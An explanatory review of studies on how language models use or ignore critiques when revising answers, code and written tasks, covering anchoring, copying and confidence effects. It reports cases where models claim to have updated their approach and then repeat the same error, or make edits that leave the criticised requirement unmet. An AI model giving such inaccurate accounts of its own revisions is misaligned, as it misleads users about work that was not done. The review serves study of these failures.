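When answers are free-form, a solver that seems to resist correction may understand what is wrong but be unable to do the mathematics. The clearest example is multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16, which has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F. For this task the researchers masked only the final sum and left the partial products visible, so a solver that trusted the critique had little left to do except add them up. No solver exceeded 20% after ten rounds. Yet both Claude solvers came close to 100% on ordinary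 five-digit multiplication, where the program masked the partial products as well. The loop was the same for both tasks, so the difference is more likely due to weak base-16 arithmetic than to unwillingness to accept correction. Some of the base-16 critiques were also faulty, and the researchers set a lower target to allow for that, but the solvers still fell short of it.

Inability can't explain the repeated multiple-choice answers, because choosing a letter that the feedback has not ruled out takes no scientific skill. The solvers also failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models got wrong, all three missed only two. On AIME 2024, all three missed 5 of the 14 questions that at least one got wrong. Most of these questions were therefore not too hard for every model of that generation, although each may have been too hard for the model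 that missed it.

### Agreeing with the critique and repeating the error

The researchers also asked the solvers about the feedback. More than 95% of replies claimed to understand it, and more than 96% answered "yes" to a second question. The paper describes this question as being about willingness to update, but the printed prompt asks whether the model *has* updated its understanding, so a "yes" is closer to a claim that something has changed.

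In one example, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The correct answer is 1/2. The model assumed the points closer to the centre form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critique explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. The model agreed, restated the point correctly and reported that this had "updated my approach". In its next attempt, it mentioned the slanted boundaries, described the region as a square, and answered 1/4 again.

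This comes close to a false claim of a fix, but the overall figures do not show how common such cases are. They include replies from solvers that went on to succeed, and the paper does not report how many solvers answered "yes" and then repeated their error. Asking a yes-or-no question after a critique also encourages agreement.

### Possible causes

An early version of the paper ruled out overconfidence as a cause of resistance to feedback. It measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment of its first answer. This average predicted whether the answer was right but not how much feedback would help. The published version adds a second measure of confidence and reports a link between overconfidence and resistance.

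The second measure, *semantic entropy*, looks at how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers drew 50 answers from the solver, grouped those with the same final result, and estimated the probability *p* of each group:

H = −Σ p log p

If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If two results are equally likely, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). They then compared H with the share of initial errors that the solver eventually corrected:

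improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

The rate rose from near zero at low entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at high entropy. In the conference abstract, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues therefore describe confident predictions as resistant to correction.

This link is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The solver had already received the critique when it produced the 50 answers. If nearly all of them still contain the same error, the next attempt probably will too. Low entropy therefore partly measures the resistance it is supposed to explain. Measuring entropy before the critique would better test whether confidence precedes the resistance.

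The researchers found no consistent link with two other possible causes:

- **Familiarity.** They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often Llama 3.3 had met the people and things in PopQA during training. Popularity did not predict accuracy before or after feedback.
- **Complexity.** Llama 4 Scout started at 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit multiplication, but improved more on the six-digit problems. This is one model on two very similar tasks, so it says little about complexity in general.

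### Making the solver try something else

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The first was to raise the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, starting at 0 and adding 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved. Open-ended questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so variety alone seldom helps.

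The second remedy also discarded answers that had already failed. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, a program removed any whose final result had appeared before, and one of the rest became the next attempt. If none remained, the program picked one of the 25. This raised accuracy on multiple-choice and open-ended tasks, so repetition explained part of the plateau.

It still did not close the gap on any of the tasks tested, including GPQA. A GPQA question can remain unsolved after ten rounds of this procedure only if, in at least seven of them, all 25 valid answers named options already known to be wrong. This suggests a strong bias towards earlier choices in those cases. But the method's gains do not show that the solver learned anything from the critiques, because eliminating wrong options is enough to solve a multiple-choice question.

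### Evidence from 2026

The closest follow-up is *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It also used a teacher that knew the solution or the test results but was not allowed to reveal them. Checks flagged a leaked solution in 0.3% of cases. The paper tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, all released in 2025, on hard mathematics, visual puzzles, competitive programming and difficult reasoning questions. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-5 outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model left many problems unsolved after several rounds.

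In one printed exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked how a solution to a differential equation behaves far from the origin, and it gave the same formula three times. Its first answer assumed that the solution shrinks towards zero, and the teacher identified this step as the likely mistake. The model's reasoning discussed the objection but included the phrase "stick with my answer", and the formula stayed the same. After another critique, the model repeated the formula without any reasoning.

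Klissarov and colleagues then trained the same model on mathematics dialogues with a teacher, rewarding it for eventually reaching the right answer. Its average score on three other kinds of problem, again with a teacher, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Training it instead on single attempts at mathematics problems left the average at 31.9%. The difference supports the view that some of the plateau comes from poor use of critiques.

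Other work from 2026 finds sizeable benefits from feedback, though with different tasks and no comparable target. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), eight reasoning models improved by an average of 11.1% when told whether their answers were correct, and by 5.6% with feedback they wrote themselves. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with planted errors, a smaller model repaired 77.9% of the errors with the critique and 42.7% without it, a far larger gain than Gemini 3 Flash's. A critique that points to a planted error is easier to use than one about a failed competition problem, so these figures do not show that the gap on AIME-style questions has closed.

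## Code and written answers revised over several attempts

The reasoning experiments scored only final answers, so a copied response and a new argument for the same wrong option got the same score. Yen and colleagues also compared the text of successive attempts at coding tasks and at written answers that had to meet several requirements.

Their protocol, Seq@K, gives a model up to K attempts at a task, usually five. After each failure the model receives feedback. Its next prompt contains the task, the attempt number, and every earlier attempt with the feedback on it. The run ends at the first success, and the score is the share of tasks solved within K attempts. The usual alternative, Pass@K, allows the same number of attempts but starts each one afresh:

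- Pass@K: attempt *t* depends on the task alone.
- Seq@K: attempt *t* depends on the task, attempts 1 to *t* − 1, and the feedback on each of them.

The feedback comes in three forms. *Binary* feedback is only a notice that the attempt failed. *Raw verifier* feedback is the grader's own output, such as failed tests or a verdict on each requirement. *Critic* feedback is a critique by a language model, written either as instructions or as probing questions. The critic may or may not have seen the grading rubric.

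The researchers tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. A model's gain from extra independent attempts barely predicted its gain from feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31.

### Resubmitted code

The coding tasks came from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, where a model writes a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revised attempts and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so deterministic generation alone does not explain the repetition.

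The 48% may understate copying because it is based only on comparing each attempt with the one just before, which misses returns to an older draft. It could also overstate copying, since independent attempts at these short functions may match by chance, and Yen and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

The next table sets the copying rates, which cover both benchmarks, beside the share of HumanEval Pro tasks each model solved within five attempts.

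| Model | Revisions identical to the previous attempt | Solved by independent attempts | Solved with binary feedback | Solved with details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The four models score within 11 points of each other without feedback and up to 52 points apart with test details, where the two that copied score lowest. Copying can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek V3.2 copied an eighth as often as Qwen3 Coder Flash but still scored much closer to it than to Gemini 3 Flash. Most of DeepSeek's failed revisions contained new code that was also wrong.

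New code can also leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In *OmniCode*, a benchmark for coding agents, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) list "comment-only/no-op changes" (a no-op is code that has no effect) as one sign that a patch targets the wrong part of a program. They had a model sort 100 failed Python patches into categories, and a significant number went into the wrong-part category. That category also includes patches that change the program's behaviour in the wrong place, and the researchers don't count patches without effect separately. The patches were failed fixes for reported bugs rather than responses to a critique, so the study shows only that patches without effect occur.

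### Edits that leave the requirement unmet

A program can find identical code, but a reader has to judge whether a changed answer still ignores the feedback. Yen and colleagues began by reading 115 attempts from 31 runs on 14 tasks and drew up 14 examples.

In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side hustles, with instructions to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. According to the feedback, it should have declined. Every later attempt still argued that AI does not make painting irrelevant and changed only the recommended side hustle, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions, so the model failed the same requirement five times. These edits go slightly beyond rewording, but they change something that drew no criticism and leave the criticised problem in place. The feedback was usable, since Gemini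 3 Flash received the same kind on this task, added the refusal in its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

The other main example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength coach from the opening section, is less clear. When it refused, the coach kept citing the men's netball team instead of the user's gender. However, the critic in that run asked questions instead of giving instructions, so the model had to work out what to add. A human reader might also feel that "men's netball team" already gives the reason, although the rubric required an explicit statement.

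Hand-picked examples can't show how common a pattern is, so the researchers wrote a prompt for a model annotator, using the 14 examples and 11 randomly chosen tasks. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each labelled 68 revisions from these tasks, and the researchers changed the prompt wherever the two disagreed. They then stopped changing the prompt and had Claude Opus 5.5 label 1,035 revisions on 102 other tasks.

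For each revision, the annotator listed every change the feedback requested and marked any request that was invalid, such as a test that contradicted the task. It then decided whether the new attempt met each request fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped 62 revisions on coding tasks with faulty tests and 131 whose feedback contained no valid request. That left 842:

- 186 (22%) satisfied none of the requests.
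- 289 (34%) fully or partly satisfied at least one.
- 367 (44%) fully satisfied all of them.

The 22% includes code that the model resubmitted unchanged, edits that didn't address the problem, and attempts at the right change that failed completely. The paper does not separate these, so the figure is not a rate of cosmetic edits. It is also a share of revisions rather than tasks. A task that the model fixes at the first retry contributes one revision, while a task where it stays stuck for all five attempts contributes four and so counts more heavily. The chance that a user's first correction has no effect could therefore be well below 22%.

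### Repairs that break something else

Revisions that satisfied none of the requests almost never passed. Many that satisfied every request also failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened most on the written tasks, where an answer passes only if it meets all its requirements.

In one such task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 rules. It broke rules 4, 8, 11 and 16 on its first attempt, rules 8, 11 and 16 on its second, rules 4 and 16 on its third, and only rule 4 on its fourth. Rule 4 required it to flag damaging generalisations about groups. The fifth attempt fixed that but broke rule 11 again by proposing rewrites of material it was supposed to leave alone. By final score, this run is as much a failure as the side-hustle adviser's, although the model acted on nearly everything it was told.

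Coding agents show the same weakness when the critique is a list of style violations. Sonwane and colleagues gave agents the output of automatic style checkers, with about nine violations per task. In Java, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared 78.5% of the listed violations but scored only 27.3%, because the scoring subtracted new violations and gave no credit if the edit made the project's tests fail.

### How much of the repair comes from the critique

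On a second try, models meet some of the requirements they missed the first time, whatever the feedback contains. Yen and colleagues measured this on DKR, a set of specialist-knowledge tasks with detailed rubrics. Five models each attempted 30 tasks.

Independent retries fixed 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed. Binary feedback and critiques from a model that had not seen the rubric did about the same, at 34.4% and 36.8%. With critiques informed by the rubric, the figure rose to 73.8%. Retrying alone accounts for about half of that, so without independent retries as a control, the critiques would appear roughly twice as effective as they are.

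The effect of the uninformed critiques also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26.0% of failed requirements with them and 37.2% by starting afresh, while Gemini 3 Flash repaired 42.0% with them and 30.8% by starting afresh. With 30 tasks per model, some of this variation may be chance. But the averages suggest that when a model leaves a requirement unmet after a vague critique, it is most likely because the critique never mentioned that requirement.

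In coding, telling a strong model only that its code failed can be enough to help it improve. This feedback raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro compared with independent attempts, but changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet could apparently work out why its code had failed, but a model cannot discover a rubric's unstated requirements by rereading.

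A year earlier, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, had separated finding a fault from fixing it. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A model produced up to five versions of its answer, and GPT-4.1 checked each version against the criteria. In *self-refinement*, the model received no feedback and could stop once it judged its answer satisfactory. In *guided refinement*, it received the criteria that its last answer had failed. They also showed two models the complete checklist without marking the failures. The table gives the share of answers that met every criterion.

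| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, complete checklist | Fifth turn, failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Without feedback, none of the 34 models improved by more than 2.6 points. When told which criteria it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. GPT-5 started higher than Claude but reached only 79.0% with the same kind of feedback, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%. When the researchers revealed half of the criteria, models generally met those and continued to miss the others.

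These results make guided refinement look slightly better than it is, because the feedback came from the marking scheme. The researchers had models write most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed criterion can reveal some of the missing content. The comparison still shows that these models could make many repairs that they did not find by themselves.

Lee and colleagues did not count unchanged answers, but the record of DeepSeek-R1 gives an idea of what happens in a round without feedback. The length of its reasoning fell by 69.7% after the first turn. In one example, about throwing balls into three boxes, the third turn consists mostly of checking that the earlier solution hangs together. The model concludes that "no substantive refinements are needed". Between its first and second answers, 1.4% of the judgements changed from wrong to right and 53.3% stayed wrong. (These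 must be judgements on single criteria, since only 8.1% of its first answers met the whole list.)

A code review helps less reliably than a list of failed criteria. Sonwane and colleagues gave agents a faulty patch and a review of it by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had seen the correct patch, and compared the results with those from a plain request to fix the bug. On a selection of harder problems, agents with the review solved 15 Java problems that agents without it missed, but failed on 4 that those agents solved. In Python the numbers were 22 and 20, so there was almost no net benefit. The agents with a review also saw the faulty patch, and its influence may have offset any help from the review.

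### Planted errors and polished answers

In their experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how detailed the feedback was while keeping the error the same. Each faulty response contained one of four planted errors: a reversed cause and effect, a missing essential detail, a wrong name or number, or a reversed logical condition. The simulated users wrote short, lazy replies. If a response reversed cause and effect, the most helpful reply would be something like "Other way around, X causes Y", the next most helpful "That's backward", and the least helpful "Nope".

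| Reviser | No feedback | Only that it is wrong | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

(The percentages are errors repaired. The paper's running text has 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3 8B without and with full feedback, but its detailed results average to the figures in the table.)

Unlike on DKR, each step helped, even the bare "Nope". A planted error is a single slip in an otherwise good answer, so a model told that something is wrong has a fair chance of finding it. The two middle columns rest on 400 responses per model instead of 2,000, so the smaller differences may not hold up. In one breakdown, Gemini 3 Flash did worse on reversed causes with the bare notice (79.6%) than without feedback (84.8%).

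In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of users' complaints without seeing them and 89% after reading them. Qwen3 8B resolved 26% without seeing them and 53% after reading them. Human annotators agreed poorly with the judge on these cases, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined whether revisions changed style or substance, a distinction few experiments make. For the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with feedback, they had a model classify the main improvement in each revision as content (facts, completeness or logic), style (tone, conciseness or formatting) or none. Feedback raised the share of content improvements and lowered the share of revisions that improved nothing.

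Because of how the researchers selected these cases, every revision made without feedback still contained the planted error, even when its formatting or tone had improved. These improvements aren't quite cosmetic edits in the sense used here, since nobody had told the model what was wrong, but they have the same effect on a reader who hasn't spotted the error.

A model that overlooks an error while revising is also more likely to overlook it when checking the result. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, compared repaired and unrepaired answers by Qwen3 8B. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it.

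Research on prose often measures how revisions change a text rather than whether they fix its problems. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions by people and by three models, with and without expert feedback. Its measures include shifts in vocabulary and in the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. These measures can show how models alter a writer's style, but, like edit distance, they cannot show whether a revision did what the expert asked.

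### Correcting a coding agent before it submits

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* tested correcting the false claims behind faulty code, whereas the feedback in the experiments above concerned the output. The researchers ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, and found 188 incorrect patches. They worked out by hand how to correct each patch, then searched the agent's reasoning for false statements that had led to the defects. They found 182 such statements in 127 of the runs.

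For each one, they replayed the run up to just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting the statement. The agent could then revise its patch. A successful revision had to repair the defect linked to that statement, though not necessarily in the way the researchers had in mind.

| Model | Release | Corrections sent | Defect repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 61 | 47 (77.0%) |
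| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 47 | 41 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 34 | 34 (100%) |

All 20 failures came from the two older models. Three replays ended with the original patch, all by DeepSeek V3.2. They made up about 5% of its replays, close to the 6% of its revisions that were identical in the much smaller coding tasks of Yen and colleagues. In one of the other failures, Qwen3.6 had called a method that did not exist. Given that information and the correct call, `obj.dict()`, it wrote `dict(obj)`, which is a different operation and also wrong.

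The successful revisions were small, changing a median of 13 lines in patches that had originally changed a median of 101. A low edit distance here usually meant a precise repair.

Researchers who judged these repairs by tests alone would have classified most of them as failures to use the feedback. In 129 of the 162 successful replays, the revised patch passed no more tests than the original, because the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour or because other defects remained. For example, one original patch let ordinary forum users create a reserved tag by typing it in capital letters. Correcting the belief behind the patch fixed this problem but changed no test results.

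The conditions favoured the agents, because each correction was true, specific and addressed a belief already known to have caused a defect. The researchers who identified the false statements also decided whether the new patches repaired the defects. They report no replays with a neutral message such as "please check your patch again", so it is unclear how many defects the agents would have found on a second look without the corrections. Still, the edits were small and in the right place, so the corrections probably led to most of the repairs.

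### Accepting a correction and applying it

A model's agreement with a correction is poor evidence that the model will act on it. *RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) was an early study to measure agreement and action separately. A model answered a request, and the user then gave an instruction that the answer had not met. GPT-4 judged whether the model's reply accepted the instruction. The user then repeated the original request, and a program checked whether the new answer followed the instruction. In a harder version, three unrelated exchanges took place before the user repeated the request.

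For email writing, with 100 conversations per model, the results were as follows.

| Model | Accepted the instruction | Applied it at once | Applied it after three other exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 59% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 68% | 39% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92% | 47% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 12% | 2% |

If ChatGPT accepted the instruction in 92 conversations and applied it in 47, then in at least 45 it agreed but did not follow through. The minimum is 72 for Llama 2 7B and 17 for GPT-4. These figures count failures to do what the model had agreed to do in its next answer. They do not measure the frequency of false fix claims, which concern revisions that already exist, but they show how far a model's stated intentions could differ from its output in 2024. GPT-4's verdicts on acceptance were only moderately reliable, matching human labels in 80 of 100 cases from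 the question-answering part of the benchmark.

That part needs more caution because the feedback was deliberately false. One user told the models to adopt the "knowledge" that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. Llama 2 13B apologised and agreed, but named the United States when asked the question again. ChatGPT rejected the claim from the start. Yan and colleagues count both as stubborn, but a user who cares about the truth would want ChatGPT's reply.

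They also tried a remedy for conversations with several instructions. A small classifier picked out the relevant earlier instruction and placed it directly before the new question, and the prompt asked the model to repeat that instruction before answering. Mistral 7B's compliance rate in question answering rose from 12.9% to 74.2%. It rose to 68.8% without the request to repeat the instruction, so most of the gain came from placing the instruction after the model's earlier answers instead of before them.

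## Experiments that show or hide the model's earlier answer

A model that revises its work normally has the draft in its input. It writes the revision one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it:

p(next token | task, draft, critique, revision so far)

*Anchoring* means staying closer to an earlier answer because that answer is in view. A repeated error does not prove anchoring, because a model that has learned a wrong figure will probably give it again even without seeing its draft. Researchers therefore also test the model with the draft removed:

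p(next token | task, critique, revision so far)

If the revision resembles the draft more when the draft is present, the difference is due to anchoring.

### Why a draft is easy to copy

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence many times in a row and recording each word's probability at each repetition. For instance, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. One earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words, even when the sentence was a string of random words. The probabilities rose further with more repetitions, then levelled off.

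The effect was stronger for sentences that were already probable. A model's own draft usually consists of such sentences, so it should be especially easy for the model to repeat. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repetition also raised a sentence's probability in larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters.

Researchers understand part of the mechanism. Suppose the draft contains "reduced deaths by 40%" and the revision has reached "reduced deaths by". Components called *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. One kind of head records at each word's position which word came before it, so the position of "40%" stores "by". An *induction head* then locates earlier words that followed "by", in this case "40%", and makes them more probable as the next word.

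*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) estimated how much different heads contribute by disabling them in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did the same with newer models predicting patterns in artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

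Models can also copy the meaning of a text without its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate attention heads for copying text verbatim and for copying the meaning of whole words. When they disabled 32 of the verbatim heads in Llama 2 7B and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same job, which would have been a cosmetic edit if a user had criticised what the loop did.

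These experiments show that text becomes more probable once it is in the input, and that particular attention heads produce much of the effect. The link to failed revisions is an inference, because none of the models received a critique, which would have added competing words (such as "14%") and a reason to use them. The ability to copy also can't explain why, in the tests by Yen and colleagues, Qwen3 Coder Flash often resubmitted identical code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, since both models can copy.

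### The change-of-mind experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested anchoring directly. They asked models questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model had answered, a second prompt reported the answer and the accuracy of another language model and asked for a final choice. This adviser did not exist, so the researchers could vary the conditions freely:

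- **Display:** the conversation contained either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.
- **Advice:** the adviser chose the same option or the opposite one, or "xx" replaced its answer.
- **Stated accuracy:** 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, where 50% is guessing.

This gives 36 combinations. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each. Its final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

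| Advice | Changed with first answer hidden | Changed with first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No visible advice | About 12% | 0% |
| Same option | Near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% is worked out from the average and the other two figures in the column.)

The cases without visible advice show anchoring most clearly, since the second prompt contained no new information about the question. The model never switched when its first answer was shown. When that answer was hidden, the model answered again, and random variation led it to the other option about one time in eight. "Change of mind" describes these switches only loosely, because the prompt didn't include the earlier choice.

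The researchers also tested four other models, with fewer questions. Three showed the same bias on average:

| Model | Average reduction when the answer was shown | Changed after opposite advice, hidden | Changed after opposite advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

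The exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The model apparently could not use the advice.

GPT-4o's results matter here because a critique is more like opposite advice than no advice. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible, so seeing an answer strongly anchored it. When the adviser disagreed, the gap shrank to about four percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o changed its answer after contrary advice so often that showing the earlier answer could make little difference.

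### Copying and authorship

To test whether the models were just copying the visible letter, the researchers replaced the first answer with the wrong one. They used a task on which the model was always right, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones. It clearly processed the question again, so copying alone can't explain the results.

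The remaining 25.5% is an average over all three kinds of advice, including cases where the adviser endorsed the wrong answer, which may help explain why it is so high for such an easy task. The test does not rule out a weaker influence from the visible letter, which could decide the answer to a difficult latitude question but not to an obvious one.

Another possible explanation was that models give more weight to anything in their input than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't have to rely on its training for any of them. It still changed 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

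The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model "of similar size". Gemma 3 12B changed that answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. This is evidence against the idea that the model only copies, because an induction head should make a visible letter more probable whoever wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own choices. But the new prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, so Gemma may have discounted the answer partly for that reason.

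### Stubbornness and excessive doubt

The same experiment found that models give too much weight to contrary advice. To measure this, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy. They then compared its final confidence with the result of Bayes' rule. If the model has confidence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the probability that the model was right becomes

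c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If the model starts with a confidence of 0.8 and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the model's confidence in its answer falls to 0.63, so it should keep that answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

Gemma 3 12B switched far more readily. With its answer hidden, it followed contrary advice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above these levels:

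| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Gemma 3 12B's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than chance and should not change the model's answer or confidence. Across all accuracy levels, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. When the model could see its earlier answer, contrary advice still moved its confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the effect of seeing the answer.

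The two biases can coexist because a visible answer raises the model's confidence too much, while contrary advice lowers it too much. When Gemma 3 12B saw its answer and no advice, its confidence was on average 0.21 above the ideal. With the answer hidden and contrary advice given, it was 0.30 below. With both in view, it was only 0.09 above, since the errors largely cancelled out. GPT-4o was 0.25 below the ideal with both in view, so the advice had a stronger effect than the visible answer. The same kind of model can therefore keep a wrong answer when it gets no contrary advice, and contrary advice can make it abandon a correct one.

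Initial confidence strongly predicted whether Gemma 3 12B would switch answers, while the early version of *Feedback Friction* found that confidence did not predict how much feedback would help. The two studies measured different outcomes. Kumaran and colleagues counted any change of option, right or wrong, whereas Jiang, Zhang and colleagues counted only wrong answers that became right. A model with little confidence may move from one wrong answer to another, so confidence could predict whether a model changes its answer without predicting whether it corrects a mistake.

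### From a choice of two letters to a full draft

A two-option question leaves out much of what happens in a revision. The answer is a single letter, so the model can't keep part of it, reword it or fix one fault and introduce another. Contrary advice also gives the model the alternative answer, while a critique may only point to a mistake. And staying close to the draft is often correct in a long text, because most of the text needs no change. So although the experiment shows that a visible answer can affect a decision, its percentages don't measure how often a model will return a faulty essay or program unchanged.

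In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied longer drafts. They gave 11 models medium-difficulty problems in mathematics, science, code and other subjects, either alone or with a complete but wrong solution. When a solution was included, the prompt told the model to check it before writing a new one. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task, so most models saw a draft that another model had written.

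The table shows accuracy on selected problems from two mathematics competitions, 13 from AIME 2025 and 21 from HMMT 2025, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
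| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The two proprietary models lost less than seven points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing on HMMT. Both models are from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be even less affected. The open models did worse with a wrong draft than with no draft.

The researchers also used the Game of 24 to examine what the models took from the draft, which cannot be determined from a lower score alone. In this game, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be combined as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and used tree edit distance to measure how much two solutions differed. The models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when the models had seen it than when they had not. The models reused part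 of the draft's structure, but usually far from all of it.

Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. The new solutions in the Game of 24 also still resembled the draft. When the researchers counted only attempts in which the model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered, sometimes doing better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much weaker. This fits the pattern of a model that agrees with a criticism and then repeats the error. The warning did not identify the faulty step, though, and a critique that did might have helped more.

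GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while taking the most common answer from independent attempts steadily improved its results. Its performance partly recovered when it wrote a general strategy without looking at the draft, then used that strategy to select the draft's useful steps. On difficult science questions from GPQA, this raised accuracy from 16.9% with a wrong draft to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it reached with no draft.

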